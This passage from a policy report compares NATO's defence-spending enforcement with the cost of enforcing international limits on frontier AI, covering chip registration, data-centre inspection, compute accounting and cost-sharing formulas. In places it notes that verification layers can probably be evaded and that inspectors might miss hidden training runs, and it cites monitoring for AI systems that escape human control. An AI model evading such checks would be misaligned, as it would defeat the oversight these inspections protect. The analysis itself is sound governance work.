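| 2025, as members reported it by March 2026 | 31 | 31 |
| 2025, on July 2026 data | 28 | 31 |
| 2026, expected | 30 | 31 |

The counts for 2014 and 2022 come from CSIS, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from NATO tables based on data up to June 2025. The last two rows follow ICDS, which expects only Slovenia to miss the target in 2026, at 1.61 percent.

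The table leaves out Iceland, which has no armed forces. NATO's tables list its GDP but no defence spending. Other sources include it. Shephard Media's *Majority of NATO countries will reach the 2% of the GDP mark* (2024) reported that 24 of the 32 members would reach the target that year and named the eight that would not, so it must have counted Iceland among the 24. Janes, which keeps its own estimates, lists Iceland and Montenegro among the members spending less than 1 percent of GDP, although Montenegro reported about 2 percent to NATO for 2025. Janes may count different items from NATO, but a gap of a whole percentage point is large.

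### How three members fell back below the line

Rutte wrote in NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in March, that all allies had "reported" spending at or above 2 percent of GDP for 2025. The word was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that all of them had spent the money. By July, NATO had replaced the members' plans with data on actual spending, which showed that three had fallen short.

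| Member | Estimate for 2025, made in June 2025 | Figure for 2025 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2.00% | 1.86% |
| Slovenia | 2.02% | 1.57% |
| Albania | 2.01% | 1.48% |

Slovenia had planned to raise its defence budget from €906 million to €1,405 million in a single year, an increase of more than half. If its GDP was about what NATO had expected, the 1.57 percent it spent was roughly €1,090 million, an increase of about a fifth. Only payments made during the year count, so a contract that slips from December to January is enough to cause a miss, and a ministry trying to raise spending by half in one year will probably have many such contracts. Czechia planned no increase after inflation and still fell short.

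The three countries together fell just under $1 billion short of 2 percent, which was only about 0.06 percent of what the alliance spent that year. The total for Europe and Canada also changed little, from $574 billion in the March report to $571 billion on a page that NATO updated in late June. NATO's estimates are therefore reliable for the alliance's total spending but a poor guide to whether a particular member has met its target.

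This had happened the year before too. Shephard Media's list implied that eight members would miss 2 percent in 2024, but NATO's figures a year later showed thirteen below it. The additional five were Albania, Bulgaria, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia.

A government can use the delay to avoid criticism. It can submit a plan for 2.00 percent and be listed among the members that meet the target, and the correction comes a year later, when attention has moved on to the next plan. There is no evidence that Albania, Czechia or Slovenia did this on purpose, but all three were among the ten members that DW, the German broadcaster, listed in March as barely meeting the goal, with figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. ICDS counts ten members only slightly above 2 percent in 2026 and warns that Czechia could fall below it again. If those ten underspend by as much as Czechia did in 2025, most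 or all of them will miss the target, and nobody will know until the summer of 2027.

### What members report and what their plans must show

Each defence ministry reports its own current and expected future spending to NATO, using the agreed definition. NATO's staff divide the figures by GDP, which they take from the European Commission, the IMF and the OECD. NATO has published the results on a common definition since 1963, so the record of what allies say they spend is unusually long and consistent. The two most recent years in each edition are normally estimates.

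The annual plans agreed at The Hague cover future spending. Because the leaders set no yearly minimum, the other governments have to judge whether a plan shows a "credible" path to 3.5 percent. In March 2026, Rutte said he expected members to show at the Ankara summit that they were on such a path (Bayer 2026, *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending*, Reuters).

Ministers also question one another in person. NATO (2026) reports that at the last meeting before the summit, on 18 June, Rutte heard "Ally, after Ally, after Ally" explain how it was increasing investment. This scrutiny is mild, but a minister with nothing to announce has to say so in front of 31 colleagues.

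Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the plans are. In September 2026 ICDS sorted the members by their intentions. Two already plan to spend 5 percent or more on core defence, and six more intend to reach their targets between 2027 and 2030. Another 16 say they will meet the 2035 deadline, but few of them have published a roadmap explaining how they will pay for it, and ICDS expects some to struggle as the deadline approaches. The remaining eight are under financial strain or reluctant.

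### What NATO can do about a miss

When a member falls short of its spending target, NATO can publish the figure, its secretary general can raise it with the government concerned, and other ministers can ask about it. The members will also review the whole commitment in 2029. NATO has few, if any, other ways to respond, because the treaty does not provide for fines or for suspending or expelling a member, and the Council cannot censure a country without that country's consent.

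These mild tools work best at summits, since no leader wants to arrive with bad numbers. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) notes that there will be no summit in 2027 and describes this as a relief for European governments, which have come to dread public arguments with President Trump. Skipping a summit also removes one of the few deadlines for lagging governments to show progress.

A single member can respond to shortfalls more forcefully than the alliance can, if it controls something the others want. In practice that member is the United States, which can withdraw soldiers and aircraft or cast doubt on whether it would fight.

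### Troop threats since the 1970s

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, spent years trying to bring American soldiers home from Europe, partly because he thought prosperous allies should do more for themselves. In May 1971 he proposed halving the force of about 300,000, and the Senate rejected his amendment by 61 votes to 36. The Nixon administration opposed him, and West Germany helped the administration's case by buying American weapons to offset the foreign-currency cost of the garrison.

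American forces in Europe shrank from 248,000 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 to roughly 80,000 now (Khalid, 2026, *NATO 3.0*). Most of that reduction happened because the Soviet threat had collapsed, and allied budgets were falling at the same time. Presidents have complained about allied spending for decades but have not withdrawn troops on a similar scale to punish it.

Trump has gone further than his predecessors by questioning the guarantee itself. While campaigning in February 2024, he said he had once told an ally that he would not protect a country behind on its payments. According to ICDS, after the Ankara summit he avoided a direct question about whether the United States would defend allies if they were attacked. The leaders' declaration he had just endorsed, however, called the commitment to Article 5 "ironclad".

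The 1966 model of free-riding suggests why such doubts might lead allies to spend more. In the two-country example, the smaller ally spends nothing because it can count on all of the larger one's forces. If it expects only some of them to come to its defence, its own spending becomes more valuable to it. With the numbers used earlier, it would start to spend again once it counted on less than about 42 percent of its ally's forces. But enemies also notice the doubt, which weakens deterrence at once, while the new brigades take years to form.

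### The force cuts of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the United States told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier and its support ships, refuelling aircraft and dozens of fighters (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon chief urges Europe to take the lead*). These had been part of the NATO Force Model, the pool of forces that members promise to make available. The cuts included a third of the 150 American fighters earmarked for NATO, according to an AFP report in Kyiv Post (2026). US European Command justified the decision by citing "fair burden-sharing" and complained of an "unhealthy codependency" on American troops (The News International, 2026, *US cuts NATO force role as Trump pushes Europe to boost*).

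The response was faster than many expected. ICDS reports that, by NATO officials' own assessment, European members and Canada had filled almost 90 percent of the resulting gap in air defence by the July summit. They presumably did this partly by offering NATO units that already existed, since five weeks is too short to build new air-defence batteries. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said that his country and others could compensate for much of the loss but needed more time, and that it was dangerous to withdraw forces before anyone knew when they could be replaced.

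The cut was a poorly targeted response to low spending because it affected high and low spenders alike. An American carrier that is unavailable to NATO is unavailable to both Poland, the fourth-highest spender relative to GDP, and Slovenia, the lowest.

### A review without a result

Hegseth announced a further step on 18 June, at the meeting where ministers were explaining their budgets. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, would spend up to six months reviewing its troops and bases in Europe. "Some countries will fail" the review, according to the War Department (2026).

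Troops work better than ships for rewarding and punishing individual allies, because troops are stationed in a particular country. The United States could move soldiers from members that spend little to members that spend a lot. Khalid notes that Poland has offered about $4 billion to host a permanent American base, so some governments value American troops enough to pay for them.

But the review grades allies on more than spending. Hegseth also wanted assurances about access to bases and airspace, after several European governments restricted their use during the American war against Iran. Allied capitals received a questionnaire that tried to assess their loyalty to Trump's policies as well as their military contributions, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift* (2026). If a government raises its budget but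 still fails the review because it refused overflight rights, it learns that higher spending does not protect it from American displeasure.

Congress has limited what the review can do. A law passed in December 2025 prevents the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe unless it consults allies and Congress and acts to reduce the risks. Estimates of the current force run from about 80,000 to 86,000 because rotations change the number. The options sent to Hegseth in September ranged from 25,000 to 40,000 withdrawals, according to an NBC report cited by Khalid, and any of them would go far below the floor. By late November allies expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly from Germany, as Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. (The United States had already announced a withdrawal of that size by May, and it is unclear whether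 this would be a second one.)

Germany would be an odd choice for a penalty. It reported defence spending of 2.39 percent of GDP for 2025 and plans to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. Days earlier, Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, had praised the "enormous progress" of Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, according to Gândul's *SUA amână prezentarea raportului privind reorganizarea prezenței militare americane din Europa*. Germany stands out because it hosts the most American troops in Europe.

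The review had reached no public conclusion by early December 2026. Colby had promised to deliver it to Hegseth by 1 December, but diplomats told AFP in late November that the announcement would probably be delayed until 2027 (AFP's *US to delay review of military presence in Europe* (2026)). The foreign ministers met on 2 December without an American decision on troops and discussed how Europe and Canada were taking on more responsibility.

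The White House may also be less eager than the Pentagon to cut troops. UA.News' *The Pentagon has postponed the announcement of its plans* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House blocked a troop reduction Hegseth had planned to announce. The United States also needs the bases for its own operations. TSN's *Трамп догрався*, drawing on Reuters, describes a Romanian base that lost about half its 2,000 American soldiers in 2025 and in July 2026 hosted nine American tankers supporting operations in the Iran war. Allies can see this, which makes the threat to leave less believable.

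### The threat to cut dues

Hegseth also announced on 18 June that America's annual NATO dues would be "contingent on other countries meeting their defense spending targets" and would go down where allies "do not spend with urgency".

The American dues for 2026 are about €790 million, which is 14.9 percent of NATO's €5.3 billion in common funding. AFP gave the figure as about $790 million, which is the right number in the wrong currency. At $1.13 to the euro, the dues are about $890 million. The Washington Times (2026) gave $933 million, which fits a rate of about $1.18. AFP also described the dues as NATO's running costs, but they include infrastructure. The American share of running costs alone, meaning the civil and military budgets, would be about €440 million.

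There is no sign that the United States had cut its payments by early December. In July, five weeks after the speech, the Council raised the ceiling on common funding for 2027 to €6.5 billion. At the present cost share, that would raise the American bill to about €970 million. The decision needed American consent, so the United States could have refused if it was serious about paying less.

The Pentagon's budget request supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than the July decision because the Pentagon probably drafted it before Hegseth spoke. Sputnik's *US to Contribute Another $218.5M to NATO Budget in FY2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.36 billion for NATO's military budget and infrastructure programme in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from about $1.14 billion. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying an American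 report on the US deployment in Europe, and the amounts add up. Both amounts are well above €790 million, although they leave out the civil budget. Older infrastructure projects, for which the US pays a higher percentage, explain part of the difference, and the Army's line may cover more than the assessed share.

The threat also has no clear trigger. The 3.5 percent target is not due until 2035, and only Slovenia is expected to miss the old 2 percent target in 2026. Otherwise, the trigger depends on whether Washington thinks a government is spending "with urgency". The United States can therefore carry out the threat or drop it whenever it likes, but a finance minister in Ljubljana or Madrid cannot tell how much spending would be enough.

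### Why withholding common funding hits the wrong members

If the United States withheld its €790 million in 2026, the other members could either do without the money or replace it by each paying about 17.5 percent more. Germany, which is well above the 2 percent target, would pay an extra €138 million. Slovenia, the one member clearly below the target, would pay about €2 million more, based on a share of the common budgets of roughly 0.2 percent, estimated from the size of its economy next to Belgium's. That penalty would be less than 1 percent of its shortfall of around €270 million.

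Doing without the missing money would be no better targeted, because it would hurt members that spend heavily on defence. Members on the eastern border depend most on shared surveillance and fuel depots, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all spend more than 4.5 percent of GDP on defence. The United States would lose too, since the infrastructure programme also upgrades facilities that its forces use in Europe.

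Collective penalties are supposed to make members put pressure on one another. If Poland stands to lose a depot because Slovenia underspends, the threat gives Poland a new reason to press Slovenia. This might work among a handful of countries, but Poland already has the strongest possible reason to want its allies armed, and it has no more power over Slovenia's budget than Washington has. Slovenia can also reason that its own spending won't decide whether the threat is carried out as long as any other member is also thought to be too slow.

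Common budgets pay for things that serve the whole alliance, which makes them a poor tool for punishing one member.

### What raised spending

Defence budgets in Europe and Canada grew 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022 and 54 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS. Part of the second increase came from Finland and Sweden joining the alliance, which added their budgets to the total. Without them, the increase is about 47 percent, or around 14 percent a year, compared with less than 4 percent a year between 2014 and 2022.

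The members' leaders signed the 2 percent pledge in September 2014, six months after Russia seized Crimea, so comparing spending before and after cannot separate the effect of the pledge from that of the seizure. Comparing countries helps a little. The table gives average defence spending as a share of GDP for four members on or near Russia's border and four in the west and south, using NATO's June 2025 figures.

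| | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | 1.40% | 2.08% | 3.40% | 3.90% |
| Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 1.08% | 1.28% | 1.45% | 2.00% |

All eight had made the same pledge and heard the same American complaints. By 2021 the eastern four had added 0.7 points and the western four 0.2. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the eastern four added another 1.3 points in three years, while spending in the western four still barely rose. Eight hand-picked countries are not a proper test, but the difference is so large that fear of Russia must explain most of it. The pledge alone seems to have done little to raise spending by governments that felt safe.

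Thirteen members, including the western four, spent less than 2 percent in 2024, and all of them planned to spend between 2.00 and 2.06 percent in 2025. The Russian threat cannot explain this, because it would hardly lead Luxembourg, Bulgaria and Canada to the same number within a few hundredths of a point. They were plainly aiming at the target, eleven years after they had agreed to it.

American pressure is the most likely reason they did so that year. Trump had returned to office in January, and Hegseth had told the allies in February to spend more. Allied leaders were due to adopt a much higher target at a June meeting, and a government that had not reached the old one would have been embarrassed. Rutte credited Hegseth's speech for the increase, according to UK Defence Journal's *Hegseth presses NATO allies as US ramps up spending*. Rutte has good reason to flatter the Americans, but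 he is probably right about this group of countries.

The thirteen members planned increases totalling about $42 billion, roughly half of the growth in European and Canadian spending that year. The pressure accounted for at most that amount, since some of these budgets were already rising and some of the plans were not carried out.

The case against American pressure as the main cause of higher allied spending rests mainly on 2024, when spending by Europe and Canada rose by about $76 billion, or $61 billion without Sweden, before Trump was back in office. When Hegseth lectured the allies in June 2026, Cook observed that he was telling them things they already knew. Allied budgets did grow faster during Trump's first term, by an average of 4.6 percent a year after inflation between 2017 and 2020, compared with 2.3 percent in the two years before, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had an effect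 several times larger.

A government's finances affect how far it can act on either motive. ICDS says that France, Italy and the United Kingdom face mainly financial obstacles. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have small public debts, have raised spending much faster. Denmark went from 1.29 percent of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 3.22 percent in 2025, while France went from 1.90 to 2.05. But France and Britain also started from a higher level, and Poland has rearmed while running large deficits, so debt slows spending increases but does not determine whether they happen. In 2025 the European Union relaxed its deficit limits for extra defence spending, which made it easier for the laggards to catch up and is another reason not to credit their increases entirely to Hegseth.

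Most likely, the threat from Russia led the countries that felt exposed to it to spend more, and the target, backed by American pressure, brought the rest up to the minimum and no further. Testing this properly would require comparing similar countries that faced different amounts of pressure, which would be hard to find because Trump pressed all the allies at once.

The pressure has led at least eight members, including Canada, Germany and Poland, to look for ways to depend less on American weapons and technology, according to the Reuters reporting in TSN. Colby told the Senate in September that the campaign "appears to be working" and that allies were buying American arms. Allies can do both for now, since European factories need years to expand. But a government that increases its defence budget because it no longer trusts Washington will eventually want to spend the extra money elsewhere.

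Growth in defence spending is also slowing. European and Canadian spending is expected to rise by about 11 percent in real terms in 2026, down from nearly 20 percent in 2025. Janes expects average spending by members other than the United States to rise from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026 to only 2.5 percent in 2030. A steady climb to 3.5 percent by 2035 would put the average at about 2.9 percent in 2030.

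## What enforcing limits on AI would require states to pay for

No international body enforces limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so nobody knows what enforcement would cost. This section starts with what enforcement would involve and which tasks each state would be tempted to leave to others.

### What governments had agreed by November 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the work had begun. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

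The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would cost either country very little and would not limit what either may build. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to report incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need some dedicated technical staff.

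The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers six American companies and no foreign government. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The one-page accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The companies will presumably pay for the audits themselves.

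The task force that President Trump created in October may add something. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said after the first meeting that it had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, as the conservative site RedState reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

The European Union comes closest to having an international enforcer, because its AI Office supervises rules on general-purpose models that apply in 27 countries. Those rules make companies assess and document risks but do not cap how powerful a model may be.

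### The work in a draft treaty

The fullest list of enforcement tasks is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than humans. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they drafted it article by article, including a clause on funding.

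The draft limits the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its threshold by mid-2025. A looser treaty would still need much of the same machinery. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the problem is the same whatever the exact rules, because inspectors always have to establish which models, data and code somebody used.

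Under the draft, governments would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and register it within 120 days. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would continuously check how the registered chips were used, with cameras, power meters and staff on site. A technical body would evaluate newly trained models to see whether the limits needed tightening. Governments would also monitor researchers, share intelligence, keep chips away from countries outside the treaty and punish breaches. Punishment would start with sanctions and could extend, as a last resort, to sabotage or air strikes on a data centre.

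Inspecting a data centre is harder than counting its machines. One method is compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as moderately feasible within a year. The operator declares what the chips did. Inspectors re-run samples to check this, then compare the declared total with what the chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, the operator cannot have hidden a large training run. However, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban. Inspectors need the expertise to tell whether a gap of that size is innocent, and people with that expertise are scarce and expensive.

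### Which tasks invite free-riding

How tempted states are to leave a task to others depends on whether the result is set by their combined efforts, by the weakest effort ("weakest link") or by the strongest single effort ("best shot"). The labels in this table are inferences from how each task works, and some are debatable.

| Task | How efforts combine | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Weakest link | One careless country leaves a gap that spending elsewhere does not close |
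| Inspecting data centres | Weakest link | Same, and developers may move to the gap |
| Export controls | Weakest link | Smugglers use the least strict exporter |
| Developing monitoring technology and tests | Best shot | Most states wait for the leader's design |
| Evaluating each model | Sum | States with few developers leave the work to others |
| Gathering intelligence | Mostly best shot | One discovery is enough, if its owner shares it |
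| Sanctions | Sum | Each state would rather keep trading |
| Disabling a data centre | Best shot | The strongest states bear the cost and the danger |

Chip tracking shows how one state's weak enforcement can affect all the others. According to Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s would reach the banned amount of training in under three hours, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and 16 would take two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, less than one modern fighter jet. A government that failed to look for a cluster of that size, perhaps saving only a few million dollars a year, could undo the work of every other inspectorate.

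An earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let countries that sign receive technical support in managing their AI systems. Such aid helps a government that lacks inspectors, but not one that tells its inspectors to ignore violations.

Other states can partly make up for a government like that, because their intelligence agencies can detect large data centres from outside the country. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A few countries with satellites could therefore find the biggest sites on everyone's behalf, but finding small clusters depends on honest and competent local police.

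The chip industry also has few producers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Only a few governments therefore have to control new chips, which makes this weakest link easier to manage than a rule that 190 countries have to enforce. Chips already sold are harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred clusters of 1,000.

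Monitoring technology has the opposite problem, because one working design could serve every country. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and conclude that the technical layers can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress. A small state has little reason to pay for that research if the United States or China will do it anyway. But a device designed by one of those rivals may contain a back door, so the other won't install it without checking it. They may need two designs, or one that both have taken apart and checked, so distrust makes work that one state could otherwise do for all more expensive.

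### What the proposals say about money

Scher and colleagues deal with the common budget in one sentence. Members of an Executive Council would pay for it through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council decides. At first the Council would have two members, the United States and China. The proposal contains no estimate of the total and no formula for dividing it.

Other countries would pay nothing into this budget, but each would have to set up a domestic agency, find its own clusters and give inspectors access. Scher and colleagues say they centralise only the functions that must be central. Like NATO, their coalition would have a shared budget alongside work that governments pay for themselves, and the governments' own spending would probably be much larger.

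Leaving the shared budget to two countries has advantages, since they do most frontier AI development and waiting for 190 governments to agree on shares could take years. But relying on two contributors makes the budget fragile. If they split it equally and one stopped paying, the other's bill would double. The Council also adopts budgets by consensus, so the total could not exceed what the less willing of the two would accept.

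Governments might also have to compensate chip owners. The draft lets private companies keep their chips, but the owners of small clusters may have to move them into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity, and note that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Buying a cluster of 100 H100s would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. There may be thousands of such clusters, but nobody will have a reliable number until governments start registering them.

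Baker and colleagues name possible funders only for research, namely government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military research agency. Their summary lists what has to be built, including network taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small clusters that both sides trust, but gives no prices. Some existing chips may also need replacing. The layers that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, need much less preparation, so salaries would probably make up most of the early costs, with spending on equipment coming later.

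*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives more detail on how to collect money, although it covers evaluations of companies' AI systems, not a treaty. AI companies would pay evaluation fees into a fund, with the amount depending on factors such as how complex the assessment is. They would not choose their evaluator, and a public body would approve the fund's budget and fees. The proposal draws on the American regulator of company auditors and the fees drug makers pay to have their medicines reviewed.

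By contrast, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that monitoring for AI systems that escape human control should be funded mainly by philanthropy, because a monitor should not depend on the companies it watches. It also raises the concern that donors are concentrated in the United States and Britain, and discusses contributions from several governments as an alternative.

The fee proposal partly answers the objection about dependence, since a company that cannot pick its examiner has less influence over the result. But only a few companies build frontier models, so the fund would lose a large part of its income if one of them moved abroad or stopped building. Fees can also be collected only from companies that declare what they are doing, so states have to pay for finding undeclared chips. Neither donors nor companies can run export controls or impose sanctions.

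### What similar bodies spend

Several agencies already do part of this work. Their budgets are poor estimates of what a treaty would cost, but they show the scale of current government spending on such work.

| Body | Related work | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models | £100 million set aside in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Enforces export controls, including on chips | About $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year |
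| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | About €46.5 million for its launch in 2024 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites | Roughly €150 million a year for inspections |

These figures date from about 2023 and 2024, and the current ones are probably higher. The first three add up to around €330 million, or 6 percent of NATO's common funding for 2026. The sum is rough because the British and European amounts were meant to last more than a year, and the American bureau controls exports of many things besides chips.

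Proposals for an AI inspectorate most often cite the IAEA as a model. Its inspections cost about €200,000 a year for each of the more than 700 declared facilities it monitors. AI inspections would almost certainly cost more. Nuclear inspectors can measure and weigh uranium, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no measurable equivalent. The draft treaty also requires an American and a Chinese inspector to be present in person and to approve each training run above the lower limit. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, which may be a better guide to staffing than the IAEA's occasional visits.

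Costs could also rise every year without any new chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after two years 16 chips could do what 144 can do today, and inspectors would have to find clusters a ninth of the size. The draft therefore also restricts research, which needs its own monitors. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Extending the monitoring to the main hardware companies would add about a million employees, although Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies rather than individual employees.

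### Where the comparison with NATO fails

NATO's members expect attacks from outside the alliance, so when Germany raises its defence budget, Poland is safer. The members of an AI agreement would be watching one another, and the two largest payers would have the most reason to cheat. If China hired more intelligence officers to check American data centres, the United States would get some assurance from the system as a whole, but it would also face more Chinese spies.

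Both powers would therefore insist on checking for themselves. The draft gives each its own verification effort alongside the shared technical body, which must pass on everything it learns to both. This is wasteful by the standards of NATO, which uses a single radar fleet to warn all 32 members, but an inspectorate run by one rival would be worth little to the other. Both powers already run large intelligence services for other purposes, so they would spend some of this money anyway. Distrust between members may raise the total cost, as with Greece and Türkiye in 1964.

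It also weakens the rules for catching cheats. A NATO member cannot block the review of its own forces, but under the draft treaty a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council. Read literally, this rule would let the United States veto an inspection in Nevada and China veto one in Xinjiang, leaving each to rely on its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues probably chose consensus because neither power would sign otherwise.

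A NATO member that free-rides saves some money, and its allies remain protected. A country that breaks an AI agreement could gain a technological lead over those that obey it, and might put all of them in danger. So the temptation is stronger and the damage larger. A shortfall in enforcement can also hide a breach, whereas Slovenia's underspending on defence never gave its allies reason to suspect that it planned to attack them.

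The AI coalition would have one advantage, which is that it could deny outsiders something they want. The draft treaty allows only members to own large clusters and sets a presumption against selling AI chips to anyone else. Safety from a dangerous model would still reach everyone, but the hardware could be withheld, like hours on a shared aircraft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes as access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. How long the advantage would last depends partly on China's growing chip industry. The draft also makes access depend on membership and good behaviour, not payment.

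NATO counts only payments by national governments as defence spending. Governments own their tanks, but private companies own most of what an AI agreement would inspect, so a similar rule for AI would miss whatever those companies spent on sensors, audits and staff to deal with inspectors. A state that made its companies pay would seem to be doing less than one that paid for the same checks from taxes. Judging members by the share of chips under inspection would avoid this problem, but each government would have to let others verify the count.

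The largest cost might not appear in any budget. The losses that Scher and colleagues list from their treaty include useful AI systems that nobody would build, the American lead in AI, and money for industry and investors. Their draft also requires operators to switch chips off whenever inspectors cannot verify their use. At 2025 prices, the chips in a single data centre with 100,000 H100s cost around $3.1 billion. If they last four years, leaving them idle for a year wastes nearly $800 million, about four times what the American export-control bureau received in 2024.

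NATO has no close equivalent to what states would give up by limiting AI. Money for a brigade could have gone to hospitals, but an army does not require a country to shut down a profitable industry. Dividing inspection costs by national income would ignore most of the sacrifice, which would fall on the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Both could ask to pay a smaller share for that reason, as the United States did in NATO by pointing to its commitments elsewhere. They would also disagree about which of them was giving up more. Washington believes it is ahead, while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, according to VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

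## Drawing up a financing plan for AI enforcement

Suppose four states agree to limit frontier AI and share the cost of checking one another's compliance. The numbers in this example illustrate how the financing choices affect each other and are not estimates of what a real agreement would cost. Members A, B, C and D have gross national incomes (GNI) of €30 trillion, €20 trillion, €8 trillion and €2 trillion. A holds 70 percent of their combined advanced computing power, B 20 percent, C 8 percent and D 2 percent. A and B loosely resemble the United States and China, which have about 75 and 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

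The four own the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. Most are in 200 large data centres, 140 of them in A and only four in D. The rest are in smaller clusters that nobody has fully counted.

A joint inspectorate would cost €600 million a year, four times what the IAEA spends on nuclear inspections. It would spend €240 million on resident inspectors, with eight at each large data centre and a cost of €150,000 per inspector. It would also spend €150 million on monitoring equipment, €120 million on spot checks of small clusters and help for poorer members, €50 million on developing better equipment, and €40 million on administration and audit.

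### Three ways to divide €600 million

| Member | GNI | Computing power | Bill by GNI | Bill by GNI, with A limited to 25% | Bill by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €30tn | 70% | €300m | €150m | €420m |
| B | €20tn | 20% | €200m | €300m | €120m |
| C | €8tn | 8% | €80m | €120m | €48m |
| D | €2tn | 2% | €20m | €30m | €12m |

If the members divide the bill by GNI, each pays €10 for every million euros of national income. B, C and D would all object, because 70 percent of the inspections take place in A, which pays only half the cost. A could reply that the inspections benefit the others, who want to know what A's chips are doing. Both arguments are reasonable. B, C and D would have members pay for the costs they cause, while A would have them pay for the benefits they receive. Members avoid choosing between these principles if they use the NATO formula, which is based on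 ability to pay.

Limiting the largest share to 25 percent would copy NATO's treatment of the United States. A's bill would halve and the others' bills would rise by half, so B would pay twice as much as A despite having only two-thirds of A's income. It is hard to see why B would sign. NATO had more members to absorb the cost, so the 2019 cut in the American share raised the others' shares by only about 7 percent on average. Applying the limit to every member would be stranger still, because four members can cover the whole bill under a 25 percent limit only if each pays exactly 25 percent. D would then owe €150 million, or 15 times as much as A relative to income. By contrast, Montenegro's share in NATO's 2024 table was only 0.03 percent.

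Under the third option, A would object to paying 70 percent of the bill when it also gives up the most by accepting the limits. Shares of computing power can also change quickly. If B doubled its chips and nobody else bought any, its bill would rise from €120 million to €200 million, and A's would fall to €350 million.

Billing by computing power would give members little reason to hide chips, because the charge would be €60 a year per chip, a tiny fraction of a chip's price. A government that hides chips is probably planning to train a forbidden model. Members would be more likely to argue about how to count chips, since they would have to decide how to weigh older ones and who pays for chips that a company from A owns in D and rents to customers in C.

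How the members divide the cost also affects how large a budget they can agree on. Suppose each government is willing to spend up to €10 per million euros of income, and any of them can block an increase. Under the GNI formula, they would all accept a budget of €600 million. If A's share is limited to 25 percent, B, C and D refuse to go above €400 million. If shares are based on computing power, A refuses to go above about €430 million. The GNI formula therefore allows the largest budget, assuming the four governments value inspections equally. A government that fears a rival's lead may accept a larger share.

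### Fees from companies and contributions from governments

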